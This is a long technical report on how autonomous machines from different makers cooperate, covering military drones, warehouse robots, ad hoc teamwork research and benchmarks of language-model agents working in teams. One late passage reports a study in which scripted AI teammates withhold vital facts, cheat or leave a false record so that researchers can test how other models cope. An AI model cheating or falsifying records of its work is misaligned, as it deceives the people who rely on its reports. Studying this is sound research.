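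The defence company L3Harris and Shield AI have integrated their software more closely. *Electronic warfare autonomy software demonstrated by L3Harris, Shield AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a simulation in which L3Harris's system gathered threat data from several drones and built a shared picture of the radio environment. A drone running Shield AI's Hivemind software used that picture to decide where to operate and how to manoeuvre. *L3Harris and Shield AI complete first autonomous DiSCO EW drone flight* (Singsit, 2026) reported the first live flight trial in July.

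| Trial | What differed | Where the coordination came from |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on Anduril's aircraft | Mission software, used in turn | None needed |
| October formation | Possibly the aircraft | Hivemind |
| Hornet and V-BAT | Aircraft | Hivemind on both |
| Legion | Platforms and their autonomy | One operator, through Legion |
| L3Harris and Shield AI | Threat picture and mission software | Hivemind, acting on L3Harris's data |

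Success with A-GRA is little evidence about the missing test, because the number of possible software combinations in a formation grows much faster than the number of suppliers. In June 2026 the service put six software suppliers under contract, all of which must comply with the architecture, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Showing that every supplier's program works on one type of aircraft requires testing six pairings of software and aircraft. But the six suppliers also make 15 different pairs that could meet in a formation. A formation of four identical aircraft could use 126 different combinations of software, only six of which come from a single supplier.

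The Air Force may avoid most of those mixtures. It plans to choose, by summer 2027, one primary supplier of mission software for the first batch of aircraft, although it can license software from any of the six over the life of the contract. A single supplier would make coordination within a formation easier, but it would not help when that formation encounters drones from an ally or another service.

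### Warehouse robots

Warehouses faced the same problem with lower stakes. A site may use one maker's forklifts, another's carts and a third's shelf-carrying robots in the same aisles. Two interface standards deal with this in different ways.

VDA 5050 comes from the German car industry's association, VDA, and the machinery makers' association, VDMA. It connects each vehicle to a central *master control*. The vehicle reports its position, battery level, load and faults, and master control sends back an order, a map of points and the stretches between them. In version 2, which the associations published in 2022, an order has a "base", which the vehicle may drive, and a "horizon", which shows where it will probably go next. The vehicle has to stop at the end of the base unless master control has released more of the route.

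Suppose robots from two makers approach opposite ends of an aisle wide enough for only one. Master control can let the first robot enter and hold the second at the entrance. Neither maker has to know about the other. The same feature would have helped the student whose software partner kept blocking a doorway, since a controller could have kept one of them outside.

Under VDA 5050, whoever writes master control still has to decide which robot goes first. A poor controller could send the whole fleet through one crowded corridor even if every message met the standard. A good one could calculate the best split of vehicles between a tunnel and a ring road and assign it, because the vehicles no longer choose routes by their own objectives.

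MassRobotics, a robotics organisation in Boston, released its interoperability standard for mobile robots in 2021. It lets robots from different makers publish their identity, location, speed and whether they are working properly. These messages describe a robot but don't give it orders. Two robots that met in the narrow aisle would each have this information about the other, but their makers, or a separate traffic manager that used the messages, would determine what they did next.

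The German standard lets an integrator control a mixed fleet, and the American one lets the integrator monitor it. Neither sets a target for how much work the fleet should do, and public measurements of mixed fleets are scarce. Comparing a site's output before and after it adds a second maker's robots could also mislead. If the site goes from ten robots to twenty and its output rises by only half, some of the shortfall may come from crowding that would also have occurred with twenty identical robots.

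Central control also needs a working connection. A warehouse robot that loses its link can stop at the end of its released route and wait for someone to fix the network. A drone over a battlefield often can't stop and wait, so it must rely on whatever rules are stored on board.

### The case for behavioural standards

In a report for CNAS, Josh Wallin notes that existing technical standards mostly cover how machines communicate, whereas people in crewed vehicles also share procedures that they learn in training. He wants the Pentagon to explore an equivalent for machines, called *behavioural standards*. These are rules for how machines must act towards one another in a shared space, for example by automatically keeping out of each other's way and line of fire. In Wallin's scenario, two munitions make conflicting assessments of a target. An interface standard would let them exchange those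 assessments, but it would take a behavioural standard to determine what they do about the conflict.

CNAS considers the problem urgent for two main reasons. Plans for future wars involve hundreds or thousands of autonomous systems, which makes harmful encounters more likely, and without a communications link, operators might not know that friendly fire was possible. Wallin also argues that reliability has to come from the whole mix of systems because no single machine can provide it.

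Wallin proposes a "system interoperability continuum", which classifies systems by their interoperability with each other, and illustrates it with case studies from the US military. Such a rating applies to a combination of machines. The same drone could rate well with one partner and badly with another, so a supplier can't give it a single rating that holds for every partner. An integrator could use Stottler Henke's levels, which describe how far two systems' activities will overlap, to decide how much interoperability to require of each combination.

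Some of the failures described earlier would yield to very short rules. Take the tugs that overcorrect a drifting barge. A standard could require each of $n$ tugs to correct only $1/n$ of the offset it measures. If they all push, they clear the error in one round. If only $m$ of them are working, the fraction left after each round is

$$1 - \frac{m}{n},$$

which is never below zero, so the barge approaches its line without overshooting. The makers can keep everything else about their tugs private. But each tug needs the right value of $n$. If four tugs all believe that there are two of them, the barge swings from side to side indefinitely.

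A rule for the search drones is harder to get right, because banning overlap helps drones with good sensors and slightly hurts those with poor ones. People who write a standard that bans drones from searching an area a teammate has taken may not notice that they are assuming good sensors.

Aviation has for decades used standards for how separately made machines behave toward each other. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units coordinate, so that if one tells its crew to climb, the other tells its crew to descend. Different companies can make the units because all the units follow the same rules.

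TCAS also shows what happens when only one party follows the rules. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, a controller told the crew of a passenger jet to descend while TCAS told them to climb. They descended, and so did a cargo jet following its own TCAS. The collision killed all 71 people on both aircraft. German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. A behavioural standard therefore has to state which instruction takes priority when two conflict. An integrator could easily overlook this if every machine behaved well in a test with no controller present.

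Military coalitions also need rules about authority. Global Security Review's *allied autonomy is creating a new seam in extended deterrence* argues that allies should publish which kinds of attack their systems may carry out, what triggers a human review and how to recall a pending action. It also proposes a common, tested procedure by which any partner could halt any system in the coalition. Shared data formats don't supply any of this. The halt procedure looks like the easiest part to agree on, since each country could still decide how its machines fight the rest of the time. The procedure would also have to resist an enemy who learned the halt command.

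### Do early standards freeze design?

Engineers have good reason to be wary of writing such rules before anyone knows what works. Suppliers will build to the standard and buyers will put it in their contracts, so a poor early choice may outlast the reasons for it.

UAVCAN, a communication protocol for the components inside drones and other vehicles, shows how designers act on this worry. Its core specification leaves open most of the *application layer*, which defines what messages mean in practice, such as what counts as a command to a motor. According to *UAVCAN Drone Application Layer SIG guidelines*, its designers did this to avoid unduly constraining practical products. Agreeing on meaning was the hard part. The first attempt, a draft called DS-015, had become defunct by the time a later group set out to standardise the layer for drones.

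Yamada and Schaefer answer the objection by limiting the standard to a single layer that everyone agrees on. Companies would remain free to innovate above and below it, as they did with the internet's transport protocols. Yamada and Schaefer also argue that without a common standard, companies still have to work with the separate frameworks that each US service already follows, which splits the market and, in their view, slows the industry down. Schaefer leads the engineering of Hivemind, a product designed to run on many makers' aircraft, so Shield AI would benefit from a universal layer, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

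Autonomy Global's *The Four Pillars of a Truly Global, Interoperable Airspace* proposes that operators agree on how their aircraft declare their intended path, avoid conflicts and behave when they lose a link. Operators could still keep their designs private. The article points out that airliners from competing manufacturers already share the sky on these terms.

This reply works best for rules that seldom affect how well a machine does its own job, such as a common way to stop or to give way in a corridor. A supplier gives up little by adopting such rules. But the way drones divide up a search directly affects the result, companies may compete on it, and the best rule changes with the sensors and with what each drone can see of its teammates. An early standard for dividing up searches could do the damage that the objectors fear.

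Standards can also change. Open Arsenal's *Universal Command & Control Interface (UCI)* describes UCI as a "living standard" that stays compatible with older versions where possible and lets each programme adopt only the messages it needs. This flexibility reduces the risk of locking in a bad design, but it also means compliance guarantees less, because two compliant machines could have hardly any messages in common.

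Updating a behavioural standard is also risky because, for a while, some machines will follow the old rule and others the new one. As the bridge and causeway example showed, changing how only half a fleet chooses its routes can make the average trip longer, so an integrator would do better to switch every machine on a site at once. Open Arsenal lists simultaneous updates across the whole uncrewed fleet among the benefits of A-GRA. If that works in practice, separating the software from the aircraft could make behavioural rules safer to revise, although machines from suppliers that stay outside the architecture would still be running the old rules.

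## Can a machine be designed for teammates it has never met?

A behavioural standard works only among machines whose makers have adopted it. A machine that could adjust to whatever teammates it found would be useful beside the others too, including finished products that no integrator can alter. Researchers call the problem of designing one *ad hoc teamwork*: the machine has to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates without prior coordination. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, counted 464 papers that use the phrase. They call the machine under design the *learner* and list three assumptions behind the problem:

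1. **No prior coordination.** The learner and its teammates have had no chance to train together or agree on roles.
2. **No control over teammates.** The learner's actions may influence its teammates, but it can't change their decision rules.
3. **Collaboration.** All the machines share an objective. Each may have other objectives as well, provided they don't conflict with the shared one.

The assumption that a designer cannot control the other teammates fits procurement well. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a warehouse where proprietary software leaves the operator able to control only one robot's behaviour. The assumption of no prior coordination is stricter than necessary, since an integrator can usually run some joint trials before deployment, and a shared interface standard is already a form of coordination.

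Collaboration is the doubtful assumption, because a standalone machine has only its own objective, which may or may not fit the team's. That needn't matter when the learner works with one of the original search drones, since the learner can search the other area. But if a teammate gains by undoing the learner's work, adapting to that teammate may achieve little. Research offers less help here because, as *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) points out, most of it gives the learner and its teammates a common reward.

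### Working out what kind of teammate it is

The commonest approach gives the learner a list of *types*, each a guess at a teammate's decision rule. The learner starts with a probability for each type and updates it after every action it observes, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{type} \mid \text{action}) = \frac{P(\text{action} \mid \text{type})\,P(\text{type})}{\sum_{\text{all types}} P(\text{action} \mid \text{type})\,P(\text{type})}.$$

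Suppose a learner and an unfamiliar drone repeatedly search two areas, A worth 10 and B worth 6, and choose at the same moment. B is closer to base. The learner's list has two types. A "richest-first" drone flies to A on 90 per cent of flights, and a "nearest-first" drone does so on 20 per cent. The learner begins with no idea which it has met, so each gets a probability of one half. If the drone flies to A, the probability that it is richest-first becomes

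$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.82.$$

| | At the start | After one flight to A | After two flights to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of richest-first | 50% | 82% | 95% |
| Chance that it picks A next | 55% | 77% | 87% |
| Expected team value if the learner picks A | 12.7 | 11.4 | 10.8 |
| Expected team value if the learner picks B | 11.5 | 13.7 | 14.7 |

One observation is enough to change the learner's best choice from A to B.

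The learner can go wrong when its teammate's true rule isn't on the list. If a drone alternates between A and B, for example, the learner is 95 per cent sure after ten flights that it has met a nearest-first drone, so it keeps choosing A. The team then averages 13 per flight, although a learner that recognised the pattern would collect 16 every time. The probabilities don't reveal the mistake, because they add up to 1 whether or not any of the types is right.

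The types can come from an expert, from recorded data or from agents trained in a simulator. An integrator who has used a product before could write its type by hand, but one who hasn't would first have to infer the machine's goal, which is a separate problem. A type can also be a rule that reacts to the learner, but this avoids the Robinson Crusoe fallacy only if someone has included the right reaction.

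### Reusing what worked with earlier teammates

When writing down each teammate's rule is too hard, the learner can go back to its own experience. Mirsky and colleagues describe a method called PLASTIC-Policy that works roughly like this:

1. For each past team, the learner keeps a record of how situations changed from one moment to the next, together with a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that suited that team.
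2. In a new team, it searches each record for the situation most like the one it has just been in.
3. It compares what followed in the record with what followed this time. The closer the match, the more likely it considers that past team.
4. It uses those likelihoods to choose which stored policy to follow.

This method can handle large or continuous problems, such as robot football, in which simulating every teammate's next move takes too long. Its weakness is that it recognises whole teams rather than individual teammates. If five suppliers each sell one kind of machine, a learner with three teammates could meet 35 different combinations. A library of team policies might need an entry for each combination, whereas a method that models teammates separately would need only five types.

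### Training against a varied population

In a third approach, developers create a varied population of practice teammates and train the learner with partners drawn from it before it works with new teammates. One method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains the practice agents from different random starting points and also keeps half-trained copies of them, so that the learner practises with less skilled partners as well as skilled ones. Other methods search for teammates that behave differently from those already in the population.

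*JaxAHT* (2026) compared many of these methods under equal computing budgets and found that none was consistently best. An integrator therefore can't simply ask a supplier to use the leading method. Adding a component that models the teammate helped mainly in tasks where players take distinct roles.

The comparison scores a learner with each test teammate as

$$\frac{\text{team result with the learner}}{\text{team result with the best possible partner for that teammate}}.$$

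This is fairer than the raw result, since a poor teammate limits what any partner can achieve. But like the local price of anarchy, it takes the teammate's behaviour as given. It is also usually impossible to calculate the best possible partner's result exactly. *JaxAHT* found that the standard estimate, made by training a fresh agent against the teammate, is often too low. If the true best is 20 and the estimate is 16, a learner that achieves 12 appears to reach 75 per cent of the maximum when it has reached 60 per cent.

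Evaluations usually average a learner's scores across test teammates, which can hide a complete failure with one of them. A learner that scores 0.9 with nine partners and 0 with a tenth has a respectable average of 0.81, but it would fail for a buyer who already owns the tenth.

### Avoiding private conventions

Agents that train together can develop habits that other agents don't share. Suppose two robots must each go to the same loading door. Each of ten identical white doors is worth 10 to the team, and a single green door is worth 9. A pair that trains together might settle on the fourth white door and collect 10 every time. Another maker's pair might settle on the seventh. A team made up of one robot from each pair would collect nothing. If many makers' robots each settled on a white door at random, two robots from different makers would match a tenth of the time and collect 1 on average.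 The green door would bring 9 with any partner that had also learned to avoid arbitrary choices.

In 2020, Hu and colleagues proposed a method called *other-play* for finding the green door. During training, the developer relabels the identical options separately for each agent, so one robot's fourth door may be its partner's seventh. A habit such as "go to the fourth door" stops working, and the agents learn to prefer choices that work however the options are labelled. The developer has to know which options are interchangeable, which is harder to determine on a battlefield than with doors.

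Researchers have tested the idea extensively in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints. Two agents that train together can learn to use a hint about red cards as a private signal to play the oldest card. They do well in *self-play*, with a copy or training partner, but badly in *cross-play*, with an agent developed separately. Hu and colleagues showed how large the drop in score between the two could be, and that other-play reduced it.

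Language models seem to avoid such a collapse. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) put one Grok 3 Mini agent into Hanabi teams otherwise made up of o4-mini agents. The two models averaged 14.9 and 11.3 when teamed with copies of themselves, and the mixed teams scored between those averages. The evidence is preliminary and covers one pair of models. The mixed teams may have avoided a collapse because both models learned from human writing and neither had spent millions of games inventing a code with a partner.

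### A guarantee about harm

A learner may adapt well on average and still do something its owner can't accept, such as driving into other robots. Zorzi and colleagues look for policies that come with a statistical guarantee against behaviour of that kind. The user chooses a measure $g$ of how acceptable a policy $P$ is, with zero as the minimum, and a permitted risk of error $\delta$. The method should then satisfy

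$$\Pr\big(g(P) \ge 0\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

It needs a log of earlier runs with the teammates, a set of candidate policies for the learner and a list of possible teammate types.

1. The method uses part of the log to estimate how the environment responds and which type best fits each teammate.
2. It uses the rest to estimate how each candidate would have behaved, giving more weight to runs that the candidate would have been more likely to produce. If the logged robot slowed down at half of all junctions and the candidate would do so at 90 per cent, a run with two such slowdowns gets a weight of $(0.9/0.5)^2$, or 3.24.
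3. It subtracts a margin for chance, which shrinks as the log grows.
4. It discards every candidate that falls below the minimum and returns the best performer among the rest. If none is left, it returns "no solution".

Being able to return no policy matters most when there is little data. In a simple coordination game for three agents, the method never chose an unacceptable policy, even from a short log. A comparison method that took the candidate with the best estimated reward chose an unacceptable one 10 to 25 per cent of the time. In a two-player version of blackjack, the new method needed about 5,000 logged games before it began to choose policies. With the looser of two allowances for chance error, it occasionally chose a bad policy from a very small log.

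The largest test was a foraging game in which players sometimes have to combine their strength to collect food. With 10,000 logged games, the method returned a policy about three quarters of the time, and never a bad one. But the comparison method also stopped returning bad policies once it had 5,000 games. So the extra safety in this test came from returning no policy when there were fewer logged games.

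The guarantee depends on the teammates' rules staying the same between the log and the deployment, so a supplier's software update could invalidate it. It also requires that the user know which policies the learner was following in the log, and that a teammate's choice in a given situation not depend on which policy the learner has adopted. If the list of types is wrong, the method may need more data, but its estimates stay unbiased. The guarantee covers average behaviour, so an individual run can still end in a collision.

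A larger limitation is that the method doesn't prepare a machine for strangers, since a learner that has a log of 5,000 games with the same teammates has already met them. The method suits an integrator who can't change the other machines but can watch them for a long time, perhaps in a simulator.

### Who builds the test partners?

In all three tests, the experimenters wrote the teammates' rules themselves and put the true rule on the learner's list. This is normal in the field. Test teammates have mostly been simple hand-written programs or trained agents that no longer learn, according to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*. In *ConventionPlay* (2026), a method for finding out which conventions a partner can follow, the test partners are either hard-coded to match conventions seen in the training population or trained to respond to such partners.

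Researchers who build the test partners themselves know exactly how those partners behave, can vary one feature at a time, and can sometimes program the perfect partner to compare against. But such tests arguably measure only how well a learner handles the variety its own designers imagined. They can't establish how well it will work with a product from a company that knew nothing about the experiment.

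Some researchers have looked beyond their own programs for teammates. One group took its teammate types from programs that a large class of students wrote for an assignment, and the RoboCup robot football competition set up a "drop-in" challenge for players without a regular team. *JaxAHT* includes partners derived from 1,299 games that 180 people played in one environment. People are independent of the researchers, but they are probably more forgiving partners than a standalone machine.

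Language models are a better source of independent partners, because rival companies build them and experimenters can pair dozens of them without asking permission.

### The Collaboration Gap

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on mazes. Each maze was a six-by-six grid with walls in about 30 per cent of its cells and a typical solution of seven to nine steps. Two agents each received a copy with about half the cells hidden, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move before making it. They had up to 50 turns to write to each other, and the only prescribed format was a phrase to end the task. Another model extracted the agreed route from the conversation, and a program checked it against the real maze.

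The main score was the share of the distance to the goal that the agents covered. If the shortest route is eight steps and a pair stops two steps from the goal, it scores 0.75.

The experiment separates three difficulties: solving a maze, combining partial maps and collaborating. Half the models were nearly perfect when they worked alone and could see the whole maze. About a third of the models did significantly worse when they worked alone from two partial maps. When two copies of a model each held one partial map, almost every model did worse than it had alone. GPT-4.1-mini could solve mazes by itself, but two copies of it averaged 0.39 and reached the goal in only 1 per cent of attempts, while GPT-5 did almost as well in a pair as it had alone.

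Here are the results for four models from different developers. The model on the left sends the first message.

| First to speak | With Grok 3 Mini | With Gemini 2.5 Flash | With Claude Sonnet 4 | With GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

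The same-model pairs on the diagonal average 0.67, and the mixed pairs average 0.74. Part of that difference comes from Claude, whose copies sometimes split up to explore separately, which the scoring software couldn't follow. Without Claude, the averages are 0.74 and 0.75. So for these models the gap is between working alone and working with any partner, and a partner from another company did not widen it. Two weaker models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.36 and 0.39 with their own copies but 0.32 or 0.28 together, depending on which spoke first.

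Which model opened the conversation could make a large difference. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1-mini reached the goal 52 per cent of the time when o3 opened, but 31 per cent when GPT-4.1-mini did.

The opening messages suggest why. A message from o3 set out a coordinate system, its map, its starting position and the information it needed, while GPT-4.1-mini explained only what the symbols meant. In one failed run, two copies of Grok 3 read the same coordinates differently, one taking the row first and the other the column. The agents had no early sign of the mistake because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order. Across 53 pairings, those that did more to establish a shared map also scored higher (a correlation of 0.69), although this doesn't prove that the shared map caused the success. Stronger models tended to copy a weaker partner's style if the partner sent the first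 message.

Davidson and colleagues then tried a remedy they call *relay inference*, in which a strong model takes part in the first few turns and a weak one replaces it for the rest. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weak models, even though o3 had seen only half the maze and couldn't have given away the route. Bringing o3 in later to help a struggling pair worked less well, and it helped less the longer the pair had been talking.

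For a task this narrow, a supplier might get much of the benefit from a fixed opening message that states the coordinate system and the starting point. The experiment didn't include one. Davidson and colleagues doubt that anyone can write such rules in advance for every situation, or impose them on agents that other companies control.

### Does mixing developers make things worse?

Two studies from June 2026 allow the same comparison with newer models. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) used a video game about defusing bombs. One player sees the bomb and the other has the manual, so they can succeed only by talking. The experimenters tried all 25 pairings of five models on bombs with a single puzzle, stopping the clock while the models generated replies. Success rates ranged from 6.4 to 40.9 per cent, and the best pair was mixed, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the bomb and Gemini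 3 Flash reading the manual. In the full game, with several puzzles and a running clock, no model paired with its own copy defused a bomb, though nine out of ten pairs of people could.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of three in a survival game called ALEM. Some tasks require agents to act on the same target at the same moment, or to finish a task soon after a teammate starts it. The researchers score these separately from ordinary progress such as gathering and crafting. They compared six mixed teams, five of which combined model families, with the average performance of the same models when each worked with copies of itself.

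| Study | Measure | Same model | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues, four models | Share of distance covered | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Parekh and colleagues, five models | Puzzles solved | 24% | 20% |
| Tessera and colleagues, six mixed teams | Share of coordination reward | 9.6% | 6.3% |

Mixing made results worse in two of the three, and in ALEM every mixed team coordinated worse than its baseline. Five of the six teams did slightly better on the ordinary tasks, so a buyer who looked only at those tasks would have missed the drop in coordination.

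The ALEM result could arise without any clash between the models. If a joint task fails whenever one participant fails, a team is only as good as its weakest member, and an average is too high a baseline. But this can't explain the worst case, in which a team of Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Gemma models scored 5.0 per cent, although even the weakest of the three scored 8.8 when teamed with its own copies. The same team scored 8.6 after the researchers reassigned the roles. These figures are rough because each arrangement was run only ten times, but they suggest that an integrator should try more than one division of roles before blaming the mix of models.

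Without messages, a team of Gemini agents in ALEM fell from 17.5 to 5.3 per cent on coordination, while ordinary progress fell only slightly. A radio link couldn't help the search drones, but agents in ALEM often have to act in the same step, which is hard to arrange without communicating.

### Who divides the work?

Teams made entirely of one model also waste effort. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave teams of one to five identical agents 20 programming subtasks. They compared the results with Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for the most that extra workers can speed up a job. If a share $p$ of the work can proceed in parallel, $s$ workers can at best finish it

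$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

times as fast as one. With five agents, the limit is about 3.6 when $p$ is 0.9 and only 1.2 when $p$ is 0.2.

In some runs the experimenters assigned the subtasks beforehand, and in others the agents chose for themselves.

| | Assigned beforehand | Chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Median speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Median number of failed tests | 4 | 19 |
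| Median wait for the slowest agent | 2.6 seconds | 1.4 seconds |

Teams that organised themselves were typically slower than one agent working alone. Agents overwrote one another's files and started subtasks that depended on code not yet written. With fixed assignments, no agent could take over from a slow teammate. Machines from several suppliers may differ in speed more than copies of one model do, which would make this problem worse, but the experiment did not test this because every team used a single model.

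### Current models with a difficult teammate

The newest evidence, from November 2026, is *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues), which tested 18 models on 240 tasks. Each model worked in a team with smaller models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba and a scripted teammate that chose from a fixed set of lines. The model did every task alone, then with a well-behaved scripted teammate, and then with one that caused a problem, for example by withholding a vital fact. The study scored each model only on tasks it had solved alone.

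| Model | Tasks solved alone (of 240) | Score with a well-behaved teammate | Score with a problem teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 230 | 96.8 | 76.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 238 | 97.9 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 227 | 95.9 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 186 | 96.7 | 65.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 216 | 88.9 | 45.8 |

When nothing goes wrong, the leading models now lose only a few points by joining a team of strangers, and some of that loss may be due to chance. Most models did far worse in the mazes a year earlier, though the tasks are different. With a single awkward teammate, the leading models lose another 20 to 30 points, and some other models lose more than 40.

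The scripted teammate is a reasonable stand-in for a standalone machine, because it follows rules that its partner can't change. The models' results depended heavily on the kind of problem the teammate caused. The leading models nearly always refused an unsafe shortcut. When a teammate held the deciding fact but did not treat it as important, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 94 per cent of tests and Grok 4.7 in 24 per cent. When a model took over from a weaker one that had cheated or left a false record, Gemini 4 Argon scored 98 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 64.

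Solo ability was a poor guide to how well a machine performed beside a problem teammate. GLM-5.3 solved 30 more tasks alone than Claude Fable 5.1, yet scored almost 20 points lower when paired with such a teammate. A buyer who compared only their solo results would have picked the worse partner, which is a good reason to test machines together before buying them.

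## What can an integrator do when the machines cannot be changed?

A joint test may show that two machines work badly together when the integrator already owns both and neither supplier will open its software. The integrator still controls each machine's inputs, such as its map and tasks, and its permissions. That may be enough to keep machines apart, choose between their proposals, change the prices they face or plan for several of them at once. This is easier if the integrator knows each machine's objective, which it sometimes has to infer from the machine's behaviour.

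### Keeping machines apart

The simplest fix for the two search drones is to give them separate areas. If one drone's map contains only area A and the other's only area B, the team collects all 16, and neither drone needs any information about the other. Separation also makes the suppliers' solo trials relevant again, because each drone now works much as it did in those trials.

Assigning each drone to a fixed area makes the team less flexible. Suppose each drone is fit to fly with probability $p$, independently of the other. If the drone assigned to A is grounded, the other still searches B and collects 6, although it could have collected 10 at A.

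| Chance that each drone is fit | No boundary | Fixed boundary | Boundary redrawn before each flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 14.4 | 14.8 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.3 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 5.6 |

With unreliable drones, a fixed boundary is worse than no boundary. Redrawing the boundary is best in every row, but someone must know which drones are fit and update the maps in time. A fixed boundary loses $4p(1-p)$ per flight compared with redrawing. This loss is never more than 1, so an integrator with poor communications might reasonably accept it.

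A boundary works only if a machine's effects stay inside it. A jammer confined to one sector still blocks radios in the next. How the integrator imposes the boundary also matters. A drone that receives the boundary as part of its map can plan within it. But if the drone still rates an area outside the boundary highest and an override merely stops it at the edge, it may spend the flight hovering there.

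The integrator can also make machines take turns, for example by cutting power to one of the overcorrecting tugs while the other pushes. Each tug then loses half its pushing time. Taking turns can also cause problems with a common type of controller that adds up past errors to remove small, persistent offsets. Such a controller may keep adding up errors while its tug waits, then make the tug push much too hard when its turn comes.

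Dividing up roles is harder with many machines. Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues note in *Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) that finding the best assignment can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly, and that it requires a central authority over all the machines. Twenty machines with five options each have about 95 trillion possible assignments. But if each machine takes exactly one task, each task needs one machine and the values add up, standard algorithms find the best assignment even for thousands of machines.

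If only some of the machines accept orders, the integrator can direct those and let the rest choose for themselves. Brown describes this as *Stackelberg routing*, in which a planner directs part of the traffic to minimize the congestion caused by the remaining, selfish traffic. It avoids some of the problems that altruistic objectives can cause. In the bridge and causeway example, altruistic heavy vehicles could end up on the long road for no benefit, but a planner can keep every trip at an hour by sending them over the bridge. Brown reports that researchers have found good results for simple networks and bad ones for complex networks.

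### Deciding between proposals

Some machines can't be kept apart because they steer the same thing. The developers of Britain's Intelligent Ship found that their applications needed arbitration for this reason.

The easiest rule to build is a fixed priority. If missile defence outranks damage control, the ship follows missile defence's proposal whenever the two conflict. The rule doesn't require comparing scores, and an evaluator can check it in an afternoon. It works well when the higher-ranked machine rarely makes proposals, such as one that intervenes only when a collision is close. If the higher-ranked machine always makes a proposal, that proposal always wins, even when it matters very little and the other machine's proposal matters a great deal.

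A human operator who settles conflicts between machines can consider factors that neither machine represents, but has limited time. Ten machines form 45 pairs, so if each pair disagrees once an hour, the operator has to settle a conflict every 80 seconds on average. The system also needs a default for when the operator doesn't answer, and that default is again a fixed priority.

A common score depends on the scales the machines use, even though it looks fairer than either. Each machine scores every option, and the arbitrator picks the option with the best total. Suppose two applications score three courses for a damaged ship from 0 to 1. If the integrator replaces the damage-control application with another supplier's, which has identical preferences but scores from 0 to 10, the new scores can outweigh the other application's and change which course the arbitrator picks.

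| Course | Missile defence | Damage control | Total | New damage control | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 9.0 |
| Gentle turn | 0.7 | 0.7 | **1.4** | 7 | 7.7 |
| Sharp turn | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 3 | 3.8 |

With the old application, the ship makes a gentle turn, which suits both. With the new one, it holds its course, which missile defence rates at zero. This happens even though every message arrives and neither application makes a mistake.

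Other ways of using the scores also fail. *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Anand and colleagues, 2021) describes one rule that follows the machine with the highest single score and another that follows the machine whose score would drop most if it were overruled. In the original example, the highest-score rule holds the course and the greatest-loss rule turns sharply. Neither chooses the gentle turn, because each gives one machine full control. After the change of scale, both hold the course.

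Rescaling the scores so that each machine's best option counts as 1 and its worst as 0 restores the gentle turn, but it discards how much is at stake for each machine. A choice between two nearly identical fuel bills would count as much as a choice between sinking and floating. Adding or removing an option can also change which one is worst, and so reverse the order of the others.

No rule avoids every such problem. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, summarise a proof based on Arrow's theorem about voting. When there are at least three actions, no arbitration rule can have all of these properties:

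- It can handle any set of machines.
- It chooses an action that every machine prefers.
- Its choice between two actions doesn't depend on whether a third is available.
- Rescaling one machine's scores changes nothing.
- No machine always gets its way.

Simpkins and Isbell give up the last property by adding an arbitrator with its own objective. They tested it on a simulated rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf. A separate module learns each task, while the arbitrator learns which module to follow in each situation. The arbitrator does not use the modules' scores and learns from a reward for the rabbit's overall success. When the researchers multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, a standard method that adds the modules' scores settled at a clearly worse result, while the arbitrator did no worse than before.

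Gupta and colleagues let the arbitrator learn a weight $w_i$ for each module $i$ in each situation $s$, then choose the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_i w_i(s)\,Q_i(s,a),$$

where $Q_i$ is the module's score. This can find compromises, and it works with modules that someone trained earlier and that no longer change, which is close to sealed software. But the arbitrator has to see a score for every option. Many sealed machines will probably output only the action they have chosen, and then the integrator can pick between proposals but can't discover that a gentle turn would have satisfied both.

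Either kind of learned arbitrator also needs a team objective, which the integrator has to write, and many practice runs in which mistakes are harmless. The experiments in both papers used computer games, where a run takes very few resources.

### Charging for congestion

When machines compete for a road or a radio channel, the integrator can leave the choice to them and change what each choice costs. A *marginal-cost toll* charges each user for the delay it causes the others. On a route that takes $\ell(x)$ hours when a share $x$ of the fleet uses it, the toll is

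$$\tau(x) = x\,\ell'(x).$$

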